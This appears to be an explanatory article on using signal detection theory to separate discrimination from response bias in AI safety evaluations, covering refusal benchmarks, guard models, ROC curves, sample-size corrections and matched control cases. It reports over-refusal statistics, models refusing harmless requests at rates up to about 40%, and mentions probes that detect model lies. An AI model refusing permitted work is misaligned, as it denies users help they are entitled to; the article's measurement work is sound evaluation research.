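# Separating discrimination from response bias in AI safety evaluations

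## Why can one accuracy figure not show whether a model tells cases apart?

Signal detection theory is a statistical framework for measuring how well a person, instrument or computer program tells two kinds of case apart when the evidence is uncertain. It measures discrimination and response bias separately. Discrimination is how well a system's answers separate cases that have a property from those that lack it. Response bias is a tendency to give one answer whatever the case. The distinction matters for AI safety evaluations because many of them test a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a model refuses a request or a filter flags a message. A system that often answers "yes" will score well on the cases where "yes" is right, even if it cannot tell them from the rest.

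Two language models could each refuse 95% of harmful requests, while one also refuses 60% of harmless requests and the other refuses 10%. A benchmark made only of harmful requests would give both models the same score, so it would not show that the first refuses far more harmless requests.

Any yes-or-no test has four possible outcomes. If refusal is the "yes" answer, then refusing a harmful request is a hit and complying with it is a miss. Refusing a harmless request is a false alarm (also called over-refusal), and complying with it is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. These two rates determine the other two. For example, a model with a 95% hit rate must have a 5% miss rate. A complete description of the model's performance therefore needs both the hit rate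 and the false-alarm rate, which no single number can replace.

The psychologist John Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, uses a memory test to illustrate the problem. A participant studies 25 faces, then sees the same 25 faces again and answers "yes, I saw this one" every time, scoring 100%. That score fits a participant with perfect memory and an amnesiac who says "yes" to every face equally well. Mixing in 25 new faces separates the two, because the amnesiac's score drops to 50%. Wixted notes that researchers still make the mistake of testing only one kind of item surprisingly often. A safety benchmark without harmless requests also tests only one kind of item.

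### Evidence and a threshold

*A Transfer of Technology from Engineering* describes how radar engineers in the Second World War had to detect enemy aircraft against random electrical noise. *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* (Anderson, 2015) dates signal detection theory to radar researchers of the early 1950s. Psychologists soon adopted it for psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, and David Green and John Swets gave it its standard treatment in a 1966 book. They could build on the work of Gustav Fechner, who had proposed in the nineteenth century that the same weight feels slightly heavier or lighter each time a person lifts it, because of noise in the nervous system. On this view, a wrong answer can be an accurate report of a misleading sensation rather than a guess.

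Each case produces some amount of evidence, which varies even among cases of the same kind. For a model that must refuse harmful requests, the evidence is whatever internal quantity makes a request look more or less harmful. Harmful requests produce more of it on average, but a harmless question about killing a stalled computer process may produce a lot, and a politely worded request for something dangerous may produce little. A graph of how often each amount occurs would show two overlapping humps, with harmless requests on the left and harmful ones on the right. The model answers "yes, this is harmful" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, which signal detection theory calls the criterion.

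*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example with two normal distributions (bell curves), each with a standard deviation of 1. The distribution for cases without the signal has a mean of 0, and the one for cases with the signal has a mean of 2. When the threshold is 0.5, 30.85% of the first distribution lies above it, which is the false-alarm rate, and 93.32% of the second does, which is the hit rate. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and raising it lowers both. The hit rate can rise while the false-alarm rate falls only if the distributions overlap less.

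Usually nobody can observe the humps, so the calculation has to work backwards from the two rates. It uses a function, z, that turns a proportion into a distance. The value z(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a proportion p of the distribution below it, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Half of the distribution lies below the mean, so z(.50) is 0. Larger proportions give positive values, such as z(.95) = 1.64, and smaller ones give negative values, such as z(.05) = −1.64.

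Now put the mean of the harmless hump at 0, the mean of the harmful hump at an unknown distance d' (read "d-prime"), and the threshold at t. The false-alarm rate FA is the share of the harmless hump above t, which makes t equal to −z(FA). The hit rate H is the share of the harmful hump above t, which makes d' − t equal to z(H). Combining the two gives the measure of discrimination:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

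The measure of response bias, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the two means to the threshold, or t − d'/2. In terms of the two rates:

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

A d' of 0 means that the system answers "yes" equally often to both kinds of case, so its answers don't help tell them apart. Larger values mean less overlap between the two kinds of case. A negative d' means that the system says "yes" more often when the property is absent, which can happen by chance in a small sample or because an observer has mixed up the answers. When c is 0, the threshold is at the midpoint, and the share of harmful cases the system misses equals the share of harmless cases it falsely flags. A negative c puts the threshold to the left of the midpoint, so the system leans towards "yes", and a positive c puts it to the right, so the system leans towards "no".

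The sign of c needs checking in every paper. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors drop the minus sign from the formula, which reverses what the sign of c means. Even Wixted's article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science is inconsistent. In the text, a participant who says "yes" too readily has a c of −1, but in the tables, participants who say "yes" sparingly have negative values.

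Rates of exactly 0% or 100% are also a problem, because z is then infinite. A common remedy, which Stanislaw and Todorov call loglinear, adds 0.5 to the hit count and to the false-alarm count, and 1 to the number of cases of each kind. A model that refuses none of 250 harmless requests then has a false-alarm rate of 0.5/251, or 0.2%. The correction keeps d' finite, but the value of d' then depends on how many cases the test contained.

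Both formulas also assume that the humps are normal and equally wide, which a single pair of rates cannot test.

### Three models worked through

Model A is the model from the opening case that refuses 60% of harmless requests, and Model C is the one that refuses 10%. A third model, Model B, refuses 70% of harmful requests and 19% of harmless ones.

For Model A, z(.95) is 1.64 and z(.60) is 0.25. Their difference, d', is 1.39, and the negative of half their sum, c, is −0.95. The threshold lies a quarter of a standard deviation below the average harmless request, so most harmless requests exceed it. For Model B, z(.70) is 0.52 and z(.19) is −0.88, so d' is 1.40 and c is +0.18. For Model C, z(.95) is 1.64 and z(.10) is −1.28, so d' is 2.93 and c is −0.18.

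Models A and B thus discriminate equally well and differ only in their thresholds, with B's 1.13 standard deviations higher than A's. Model C's humps are about twice as far apart as theirs. The last four columns of the table give the percentage of correct responses on tests that differ only in their base rate, the share of cases that are harmful.

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c | All harmful | 90% harmful | 50% harmful | 10% harmful |
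|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .95 | .60 | 1.39 | −0.95 | 95.0 | 89.5 | 67.5 | 45.5 |
| B | .70 | .19 | 1.40 | +0.18 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 75.5 | 79.9 |
| C | .95 | .10 | 2.93 | −0.18 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 92.5 | 90.5 |

A and C tie on the all-harmful test, although they differ greatly in discrimination. A and B discriminate equally well, but A scores about 18 points higher than B when 90% of the requests are harmful, and B scores 34 points higher than A when 10% are. The ranking of A and B depends on the share of harmful requests in the test, not on how well they discriminate. A program that refuses every request without reading it would score 90% on the 90%-harmful test, slightly above Model A.

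Balancing the test solves only part of the problem. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the percentage of correct responses equals balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each kind of case. The program that refuses everything then falls to 50%, which is chance level, but A and B still differ by 8 points. Wixted gives a similar example from memory research. A participant with 84% hits and 16% false alarms averages 84% correct, and another with 98% hits and 50% false alarms averages 74%, yet both have a d' of about 2.0. Under balanced accuracy, a system gains nothing by answering "yes" to everything, but it still scores lower if its threshold is far from the midpoint.

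The F1 score, common in machine learning, doesn't solve this problem either. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses it to summarize refusal in one figure. F1 combines the hit rate with precision, the share of a model's refusals that fall on harmful requests. Precision accounts for false alarms, but it also depends on the base rate. On the test where 90% of requests are harmful, the program that refuses everything would have the highest F1, .95, compared with .94 for Model A and .81 for Model B.

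Real models show both patterns. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, tested 24 models on freshly generated prompts. Anthropic's Claude-3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-120B responded safely to almost the same share of harmful prompts, 99.3% and 99.4%. But Claude-3.5 refused 32.2% of harmless questions on sensitive-sounding subjects, while GPT-120B refused 12.7%, a difference much like the one between Models A and C. GPT-5 and Claude-4.5 differ as Models A and B do, but by less. GPT-5 responded safely to 96.9% of harmful prompts and refused 7.2% of harmless ones, while Claude-4.5 responded safely to 93.2% and refused 3.2%. GPT-5 ranks almost 4 points higher on harmful prompts, but these rates give both models a d' of about 3.3, with a c of −0.20 for GPT-5 and +0.18 for Claude-4.5.

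These d' values are rough. Deniz and colleagues count a safe reply to a harmful prompt as a success even when the model did not refuse, but on harmless prompts they count refusals, so a "yes" answer is not quite the same for the two sets of prompts. The harmless prompts were also not written as counterparts to the harmful ones. The nearly equal values for GPT-5 and Claude-4.5 illustrate how a ranking can mislead, but they should not be taken as measurements of the two models.

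A model's error rate on toxic prompts also does not predict its error rate on benign ones. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 models with publicly available weights. On one benchmark, Meta's Llama-3-8B gave harmful help on 0.30% of toxic prompts and refused 11.12% of benign ones, while Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B gave harmful help on 0.16% and refused 0.80%. Airavata refused 40.70% of benign prompts and still gave harmful help on 11.70% of toxic ones. Across all the models, the correlation between the two error rates was −0.032, effectively zero.

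Signal detection theory offers one way to interpret that correlation. If models differed only in response bias, those that refused more harmless requests would help with fewer harmful ones, and the correlation would be clearly negative. If they differed only in discrimination, both kinds of error would rise and fall together. A correlation near zero is compatible with models that differ in both respects, although 21 models are too few to establish this. Deniz and colleagues report a strong link between safety and over-refusal in their models, as one would expect if the models differed mainly in bias. The two studies used different models and prompts, so both results could be correct for their own samples.

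### What counts as the signal

In signal detection theory, a case that has the property being tested for is a signal and a case that lacks it is noise, whatever the subject matter. Applying the theory to an AI system requires deciding which cases are signals and which responses count as "yes".

In tests of refusal, the signal is a harmful request and a "yes" is a refusal. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, use this setup and count any other response, including a clarifying question or an offer of safer help, as a "no". Ten models with public weights, tested on 850 requests, had d' values between 0.98 and 3.02, which gives an idea of the usual scale. They caution that the method measures only how well refusals separate the two kinds of request, and that a model might recognise a harmful request and comply anyway.

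In content classification, the signal is a harmful piece of text and the "yes" is a flag. The classifier is often a guard model, a separate model that labels a chatbot's incoming requests or its responses. Some classifiers produce a score, which makes both the evidence and the threshold visible. Stanislaw and Todorov give a similar example from psychology, in which a child who scores 10 or more on a checklist receives a diagnosis of attention deficit disorder.

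Stanislaw and Todorov list lie detection among the established applications of signal detection theory. Here the signal is a lie, and a "yes" is the verdict that a statement is a lie. The detector may be a second model that reads the conversation, or a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. A detector that labels every statement a lie catches every lie.

In self-report, a model answers a question about itself, for instance whether it would refuse a certain request or whether researchers have just altered its internal activity. The signal is present when the thing asked about is true, and a "yes" is the model's claim that it is. But a model may say "yes" whether or not the signal is present, a difficulty that hearing tests have long faced. EBSCO's *Signal detection theory* describes how experimenters expose listeners who report a sound every time by including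 "catch" trials, in which a warning light comes on but no sound follows.

Psychologists usually call discrimination "sensitivity". Stanislaw and Todorov trace the name to signal detection theory's origins in perception, since a tone seems louder to a listener with more sensitive hearing. In medicine, "sensitivity" means the hit rate, which machine-learning papers call recall or the true positive rate. Two models can be equally sensitive in one sense but not in the other. Model A is more sensitive than Model B in the medical sense (.95 against .70), but they are equal in the psychological sense. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, keeps the psychologists' usage for language models, while Gupta and Tanwisuth write "discriminability". "Discrimination" avoids confusion with the medical term, but Deniz and colleagues use it for a property of a benchmark, the share of pairs of models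 whose scores differ by more than one percentage point.

### Why a bias is not an error

In signal detection theory, "bias" describes only where the threshold for answering "yes" lies, so it is not a fault in itself. Every system that gives yes-or-no answers on uncertain evidence must have such a threshold. NYU's *Signal Detection Theory* compares two equally well-trained doctors who look at the same scan for a tumour but weigh misses and false alarms differently. One thinks that a missed tumour could be fatal while a false alarm means a routine biopsy, and so leans towards "yes". The other worries more about needless surgery, expects the next check-up to catch any real tumour, and leans towards "no".

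Expectations also move the threshold. According to EBSCO, listeners who know that few trials are silent say "yes" more often than listeners who expect many silent trials, even when the sounds are identical. This is a sensible response to the odds, but it means that a hit rate measured under one mixture of cases may not hold under another, even if the listeners' hearing is unchanged.

Separating discrimination from response bias is useful because the two kinds of problem call for different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The usual cause is a change in response bias, and the remedies based on this finding would have failed if the inspectors had been losing their ability to see the faults. Stanislaw and Todorov also describe how, in 1949, the president of the Radiological Society of North America noted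 that different radiologists classified the same X-ray differently. This was puzzling until researchers traced part of the disagreement to different thresholds. Radiologists were then instructed to read all the images with a low threshold first, then re-read only the ones they had marked as positive, using a high threshold.

Model A's low threshold could likewise be reasonable where a harmful answer does great damage and a needless refusal does little. But no threshold gives the model both a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate. With a d' of 1.39, a hit rate of 95% comes with a false-alarm rate of 60%, and raising the threshold until false alarms fall to Model C's 10% would lower the hit rate to about 54%.

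## How do ROC curves test the separation, and when do d' and c mislead?

The 54% figure for Model A is a prediction from one observed pair of rates, and it assumes that the two humps are normal and equally wide. To check it, a researcher needs the system's hit and false-alarm rates at several thresholds. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If only the system's threshold changes, its points move along the same curve, but if its discrimination changes, they move to a different one.

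### Building the curve

Graded scores provide several thresholds. Stanislaw and Todorov give an example with invented ratings from an observer who judged 50 signal cases and 25 noise cases on a scale from 1 (certainly no signal) to 6 (certainly a signal). The same numbers could be a guard model's ratings of 50 harmful and 25 harmless messages.

The strictest threshold counts only a 6 as "yes". The observer gave a 6 to 18 signal cases and no noise cases, so the hit rate is .36 and the false-alarm rate is 0. Counting a 5 as "yes" too adds 12 hits and 7 false alarms, raising the rates to .60 and .28. Each further step down the scale adds a point to the ROC curve.

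| Ratings counted as "yes" | Hits (of 50) | False alarms (of 25) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | 0 | .36 | 0 (.02) | 1.70 | +1.21 |
| 5–6 | 30 | 7 | .60 | .28 | 0.84 | +0.16 |
| 4–6 | 38 | 10 | .76 | .40 | 0.96 | −0.23 |
| 3–6 | 46 | 11 | .92 | .44 | 1.56 | −0.63 |
| 2–6 | 50 | 17 | 1 (.99) | .68 | 1.86 | −1.40 |

The values in brackets replace rates of 0 and 1.

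A system that answers only "yes" or "no" gives one point on the ROC curve per run, so the researcher has to repeat the test under different instructions. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Wixted describes a memory test run three times, with instructions first to say "new" only when sure, then to expect equal numbers of old and new items, and finally to say "old" only when sure. The first two instructions could produce the two pairs of rates from Wixted's earlier example, which share a d' of about 2. If the third moved the threshold as far above the midpoint as the first moved it below, the rates would be .50 and .02. System prompts could serve the same purpose for a language model, as long as they change only the threshold.

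### The expected curve and the area under it

Rearranging the formula for d' gives the curve that equal normal humps would produce:

H = Φ[z(FA) + d']

Φ reverses z, turning a distance back into a proportion. For Model A at a false-alarm rate of 10%, z(FA) is −1.28. Adding the d' of 1.39 gives 0.11, and Φ(0.11) gives a hit rate of 54%. When d' is 0, the curve is the diagonal of the plot.

The area under the curve, or AUROC, summarises discrimination over all thresholds. It is .5 for a system that cannot tell the cases apart and 1 for one that separates them perfectly. It also equals the chance that a randomly chosen signal case scores higher than a randomly chosen noise case. The ratings above give 50 × 25 = 1,250 such pairs. The signal case scores higher in 1,000 of them, counting each tie as half, so the AUROC is .80. Joining the five points with straight lines gives the same area. A smooth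 curve fitted to them gives .82, because it bows above the straight lines between the points.

For equal normal humps the area follows from d'. The difference between the evidence from a signal case and the evidence from a noise case has a mean of d' and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The chance that this difference is positive is therefore:

AUROC = Φ(d'/√2)

Model A's d' of 1.39 corresponds to an AUROC of .84, and Model C's 2.93 to .98.

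A researcher can also run this comparison directly by showing the observer one case of each kind and asking which is the signal. This task, called two-alternative forced choice, requires no threshold, and Wixted accepts even the percentage of correct choices as a measure of discrimination. Stanislaw and Todorov add that the observer must not favour one of the alternatives in advance. A language model that tends to choose whichever text comes first would violate this condition, so each pair should appear in both orders.

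### When the humps differ in width

Plotting z(H) against z(FA) turns the ROC curve into a straight line, the z-ROC, if the noise and signal distributions are both normal. The slope of this line is the standard deviation of the noise distribution divided by that of the signal distribution. The slope is 1 if the standard deviations are equal, and below 1 if the evidence varies more among signal cases.

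If the slope is not 1, d' depends on the threshold. Take a classifier whose line has a slope of 0.6 and a height of 1 where z(FA) is 0. At a false-alarm rate of 50%, its hit rate is 84% and its d' is 1.0. At 10% false alarms, the hit rate is 59% and d' is 1.5, and at 1% they are 35% and 1.9. Someone comparing the first d' with the last would conclude that discrimination had nearly doubled, when only the threshold had moved. Moving the threshold by one standard deviation of the noise distribution also changes c by only 0.8, instead of the 1 it would change by if the slope were 1.

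In the table of ratings, d' ranges from 0.84 to 1.86 for one observer in one session. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute the spread to unequal widths, with a fitted slope of 1.28. That is probably only part of the explanation, since the two largest values both use a substitute for a rate of 0 or 1. The slope estimate also depends on the fitting method. Ordinary regression of z(H) on z(FA) gives 0.99, which looks like equal widths, while regressing z(FA) on z(H) puts the same slope at 1.23. Both rates contain sampling error, but ordinary regression allows for it in only one, so Stanislaw and Todorov recommend software written for rating data.

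Once the slope s is known, a corrected measure stays constant along the line:

d_a = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s·z(FA)]

For the classifier with the slope of 0.6, d_a is 1.21 at all three thresholds. When s is 1, d_a equals d'.

### Language models at seven temperatures

A preregistered study that Cacioli published in March 2026 suggests that unequal widths are normal for language models. It tested whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Three small models, Meta's Llama-3-8B in its base and instruction-tuned versions and Mistral-7B-Instruct, each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperature settings, for 168,000 answers in all. Temperature controls how often a model chooses words other than the most likely one. A correct answer was the signal, and the evidence was the average log-probability that the model assigned to its own answer. Cacioli divided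 this score into 20 bins and used each boundary between bins as a threshold.

The z-ROC slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, which means confidence varied more among correct answers than among wrong ones. Cacioli gives the range as .52 to .84, though the base model's slopes reach .87 elsewhere in the paper. The tuned models had the lowest slopes, below the roughly .80 typical of human recognition memory.

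Cacioli's main hypothesis was that changing the temperature would act like changing the payoffs in a human experiment, shifting the criterion without affecting AUROC. Cacioli would have counted any change in AUROC within .016 as no change, but AUROC rose by .071 to .146 between the lowest temperature and the highest. The criterion c also became less liberal, moving from as low as −2.88 towards −1.40, although the paper's account of temperature implies that higher temperatures should make the models more liberal.

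As temperature rose, the base model's AUROC on trivia questions increased from .751 to .857, while its share of correct answers fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. Changing the temperature changes the answers being judged, whereas paying a listener differently in a tone-detection experiment leaves the tone the same. At high temperatures a model probably produces more wrong answers that it rates as very unlikely, and these are easy to separate from the right ones, so the rise in AUROC does not show that the model had more knowledge.

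The AUROCs are more trustworthy than the fitted values of d_a. At a temperature of 1.0, Cacioli calls Mistral the better discriminator because its d_a was 1.97, against 1.39 for the tuned Llama. But Mistral's AUROC was lower, .713 against .773, and if the underlying distributions were normal, a d_a of 1.97 would correspond to an AUROC of about .92. Cacioli warns that sparse bins inflated Mistral's d_a, and an alternative binning put it between 1.45 and 1.59. The same problem affects the claim that instruction tuning changed Llama's criterion but hardly changed its discrimination. The two versions differ by only 0.055 in d_a, but by .063 in AUROC, about four times the margin that would have counted as no change. The paper's printed formula for d_a also applies s to z(H) instead of z(FA), so its value would not be constant along the line.

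Scoring errors add some doubt. Human reviewers checked 1,200 of the automatic scorer's judgments and found that it had rejected 30.1% of the correct answers. Cacioli argues that these errors lower the estimates equally at every temperature because the same questions produce the same wordy answers, but the study's central finding is that temperature changes the answers.

The choice of noise cases strongly affects d_a. In a further experiment, Cacioli had the models score reference answers known to be correct and compared those scores with the scores for the models' own wrong answers. In most conditions d_a was about 0, but it rose to between 1.7 and 3.4 when randomly chosen wrong answers replaced the models' own. The models' own errors were fluent, and log-probability increases with fluency as well as truth.

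### Measures that assume no bell curve

Counting pairs, as in the 1,000 wins out of 1,250, gives an AUROC without assuming any shape for the distributions. When only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate are available, psychologists often use A', which averages the largest and smallest areas that could lie under an ROC curve through that point. Wixted objects that any measure computed from a single point implies a theory, even if the measure is advertised as theory-free. In Stanislaw and Todorov's ratings, A' ranged from .72 to .88 as the threshold moved, so it did not remove response bias either.

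J. D. Balakrishnan raised a more basic objection, arguing from 1998 onwards that the usual measures are flawed and that signal detection models do not fit real ROC curves. Kornbrot (2005), in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*, used Balakrishnan's data to test the two replacement measures he had proposed. One, S', adds up the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate at every point of a confidence scale. The other, Ω, measures bias by counting answers given at confidence levels where the observer is wrong more often than right.

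Four people judged the lengths of lines, first under neutral conditions and then with a reason to favour one answer. S' fell for all four in the second condition because they used fewer points on the scale. The bias measure Ω stayed close to zero throughout, although the other bias measures changed. According to Kornbrot, Balakrishnan had stopped promoting S' by 2004.

Kornbrot's results also show that a z-ROC slope below 1 can reflect the shape of the distributions instead of unequal widths. The estimated ratio of widths was 0.79, clearly different from 1, when the distributions were assumed to be normal, but 0.99 when they were assumed to be logistic, which gives them heavier tails. The two models fit about equally well. Cacioli's slopes near .5 are much further from 1, but a non-normal shape could still account for part of the difference.

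Kornbrot found that a single pair of rates measured discrimination as well as a full curve. This is somewhat reassuring for refusal tests, which usually supply only one pair, but the finding comes from four people doing one task with thresholds near the middle of the scale. Estimates of discrimination fell at extreme confidence levels, which is where a guard model operates if it is allowed to flag only one harmless message in a thousand.

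### What a single operating point can hide

A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates fits many different ROC curves. It also can't separate noise in the evidence from noise in the threshold. Kornbrot points out that an answer depends on the difference between the evidence and the threshold, so their variances add. If a model would have a d' of 2 with a fixed threshold, but its threshold varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1, the measured d' is 2/√2, or 1.41. A lower d' may therefore mean that a model applies its threshold inconsistently, even if it recognises harm just as well.

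The criterion c can also mislead, because the midpoint from which it is measured moves when discrimination improves. Suppose that training raises a model's d' from 1 to 3 while its false-alarm rate stays at 6.7%. Then c falls from +1 to 0, so the model appears more inclined to refuse, although it refuses the same share of harmless requests as before.

Some systems give the same answer to every case. If a model answers "no" on every trial, its hit and false-alarm rates are both 0, and most researchers then set d' to 0 by convention. That value does not measure the evidence inside the model. A person who truthfully reports seeing no light on any trial may still pick the correct location of a very faint light when forced to choose. Graded scores or a forced choice can reveal discrimination even when the system's yes/no answers never vary.

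If the two humps are equally wide and d' is positive, the whole ROC curve lies above the diagonal, so shifting the threshold cannot push the hit rate below the false-alarm rate. When the hit rate is lower and the sample is large enough to rule out chance, the system's evidence tends to favor the wrong answer. This may be happening with some language models that score below chance when judging which texts they wrote. If the widths are unequal, however, a threshold shift alone can push the hit rate below the false-alarm rate near an end of the curve. For example, a z-ROC line with a slope of 0.6 and a height of 0.3 crosses the diagonal at a false-alarm rate of about 77%, and beyond that point the hit rate is lower than the false-alarm rate.

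### Perfect scores and small test sets

The loglinear correction sets a ceiling on d' that rises with the number of test cases. With N cases of each kind, a perfect score becomes a hit rate of 1 − 1/[2(N + 1)] and a false-alarm rate of 1/[2(N + 1)]. For 15 cases of each kind, these rates are .969 and .031, so the highest possible d' is 3.7. For 250 of each kind, it is 5.8. A model that misses 5 of 250 harmful requests and refuses 5 of 250 harmless ones gets a d' of 4.0, higher than a model that makes no mistakes on the smaller test. Near the ceiling, d' values from test sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

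Unequal class sizes can also produce a positive d' for a program that doesn't discriminate between harmful and harmless requests. If a program refuses every request in a test with 250 harmful and 25 harmless ones, its corrected refusal rates are .998 and .981, which give a d' of 0.81.

The older alternative, which Stanislaw and Todorov use in their table, changes only rates of 0 and 1, by half a case. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, simulated both rules, with 10,000 runs for each combination of settings. On average, the loglinear rule always underestimated the true d', while the older rule could err in either direction and usually erred by more. Both did worst at extreme thresholds, such as that of a model that refuses almost everything. With a true d' of 1, a false-alarm rate of 95% and 100 trials, the older rule gave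 an average estimate of 0.56. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, still prefer the older rule because they consider the thresholds in Hautus's simulations unrealistically extreme.

Brown and White, in *The optimal correction for estimating extreme discriminability*, call such corrections arbitrary, and with few cases the choice of correction can affect the estimate more than the data do. Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, computed the average estimate for a true d' of 5 with eight cases of each kind. Replacing a count of 0 with 0.5 gave 3.0, and replacing it with 0.0001 gave 8.1. He judged 50 to 100 cases of each kind probably sufficient for a d' below 3, but found that as many as 1,000 are necessary as d' approaches 5. Miller also simulated experiments comparing two groups with identical discrimination, one tested on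 20 cases of each kind and the other on 80. The smaller test produced a significantly higher d' in 8.8% of the experiments, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance.

### Putting an interval on d'

The usual approximation for the variance of d' adds one term for each rate:

Var(d') ≈ H(1 − H)/[N₁φ(z(H))²] + FA(1 − FA)/[N₀φ(z(FA))²]

N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of signal and noise cases, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of d'. If Model A's rates came from 100 requests of each kind, the interval around its d' of 1.39 would be 0.91 to 1.87. With 1,000 of each kind, it would narrow to 1.24 to 1.54.

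Miller found this interval quite accurate with at least 50 to 100 cases of each kind. For smaller samples, he computes d' for every possible combination of hit and false-alarm counts and weights each value by its probability. Suero and colleagues compared the methods in 72 simulated conditions and recommend Miller's method, because the approximation can greatly overstate the variance.

Another option is the bootstrap, which resamples the cases many times and recalculates d' each time. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) provides software for it and argues for multilevel regression models as an alternative. If a test contains several paraphrases of each request, they should be resampled as a group because they are not independent.

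A confidence interval cannot correct an estimate of d' that has reached its ceiling. In Miller's figures, when the true d' is 5 and there are 32 cases of each kind, the estimates average 4.19 with a standard deviation of 0.19. They vary little because so many samples contain no errors and receive the same maximum value. An interval built from that standard deviation would be narrow and usually lie entirely below the true value.

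## What makes a control case fair?

A confidence interval around d' accounts for the number of control cases but not for how well they were chosen. Cacioli's d_a values, for example, depended heavily on which wrong answers served as the noise cases. Refusal tests have the same weakness. If the harmful requests all concern weapons and the harmless ones concern cooking, a model that refuses every request containing the word "bomb" will get a high d'. A fair control lacks the property being tested but shares with the test case whatever else could produce the same answer. No single control shares everything, so researchers need a different one for each rival explanation.

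### Matching harmless requests to harmful ones

The simplest way to match a control to a harmful request is by topic. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) pairs a request for a fake charity's business plan with a request to describe businesses that have misused charitable donations. A model that refuses anything about charity fraud will refuse both, so evaluators can use the pair to detect refusals based on topic.

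López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tested a model on 1,539 pairs of political requests that differ in intent. After training on refusals, the model refused 91.88% of the harmful requests and 32.94% of the harmless ones. Adding similar pairs to the training data lowered these rates to 87.72% and 4.16%. The two rates together show that d' rose from about 1.8 to 2.9, whereas the harmful requests alone would have shown a small loss of safety.

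Topic-matched requests can still differ in many words. A stricter control keeps the wording and flips one decisive fact. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) ask models whether using a humidifier is wise in a very dry room, then ask the same about a dangerously wet room. A model that knows only what humidifiers do could answer "yes" both times. They also ask about a dehumidifier in each room, so neither the tool nor the room alone predicts the answer. When a model says "yes" in both rooms, its internal preference for "yes" over "no" can help distinguish two explanations. The preference is the same in both rooms if the model ignores the room's state, but a model that is merely too permissive may favour "yes" more strongly in the dry room.

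For an agent, the decisive fact can be a record it has to look up. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers made one such record unavailable and left the task unchanged. Three agents acted less often without the record, by 37 to 45 percentage points, but still acted in about half of the episodes. An agent's decision to act in the original task is therefore weak evidence that it relied on the record.

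A third kind of control puts harmless content in the same format as the harmful content. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) gave robot-control models kitchen tasks with a harmful reason attached, such as turning on a stove to burn a cat. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, never completed these tasks, which could look like refusal. But it completed 19 of 20 tasks without a reason and none of 560 with one, whether harmful or harmless, so the added sentence itself stopped the robot. Likewise, a test of harmful requests written in code needs harmless requests in the same code.

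### Sham trials and questions with a known "no"

A sham trial is identical to a real one except that the event to be detected is left out, as in the silent "catch" trials of hearing tests. Researchers who ask a model whether they have just altered its internal activity need trials in which they altered nothing, because the question alone may prompt a "yes".

Edits to a text need a similar control. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) rewrites the evidence in a patient's note so that it supports a different diagnostic code. One control version of the note contains an irrelevant edit of the same length, and another presents the original material in a different order. If these versions change the model's answer as much as the real edit does, the model is reacting to the change in the text rather than to the evidence.

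Sham trials cannot reveal side effects of the event the model is supposed to detect. For example, altering a model's activity might make it say "yes" to everything. This would look like detection, because the model would still say "no" on sham trials, where nothing is altered. To test for this, researchers can ask an unrelated question whose true answer is "no", such as whether Paris is in Germany, while the alteration is in place. If "yes" answers to that question also rise, the model may not have detected the alteration.

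### Reversed wording

A model may also favour one answer word regardless of the question. If "yes" means "act", a preference for the word "no" looks like reluctance to act. To check for this, Dong and colleagues also asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant "act".

Let τ be the amount of evidence at which the model would start to act if it had no preferred word, and let b be the strength of its preference for "no". The preference raises the threshold for acting in the original wording and lowers it in the reversed one:

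t₁ = τ + b

t₂ = τ − b

The average of the two measured thresholds recovers τ, and half their difference recovers b:

τ = (t₁ + t₂)/2

b = (t₁ − t₂)/2

Suppose a model acts in 58% of the cases that call for action and 4% of those that don't. Under the reversed wording, the rates are 92% and 27%. Both pairs give a d' of about 2, but c is +0.8 in the original wording and −0.4 in the reversed one. The average of the two c values, +0.2, measures reluctance to act, and half their difference, 0.6, measures preference for the word "no", so that preference accounts for most of the apparent reluctance in the original wording.

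Dong and colleagues found this pattern in four of 16 models. For three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, b was between +3 and +4, while τ was within one unit of zero. The other 12 remained reluctant to act after the correction. The exact values of b are unreliable because the evidence scale runs only from −3 to +3, and thresholds beyond it are extrapolated.

Averaging the two wordings cancels b only if the model discriminates equally well in both. The thresholds in this study are roughly proportional to c divided by d', so if a negative question confuses the model, d' falls and the reversed threshold moves further from zero. Researchers should compare discrimination in the two wordings before averaging.

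### The same correction with ratios

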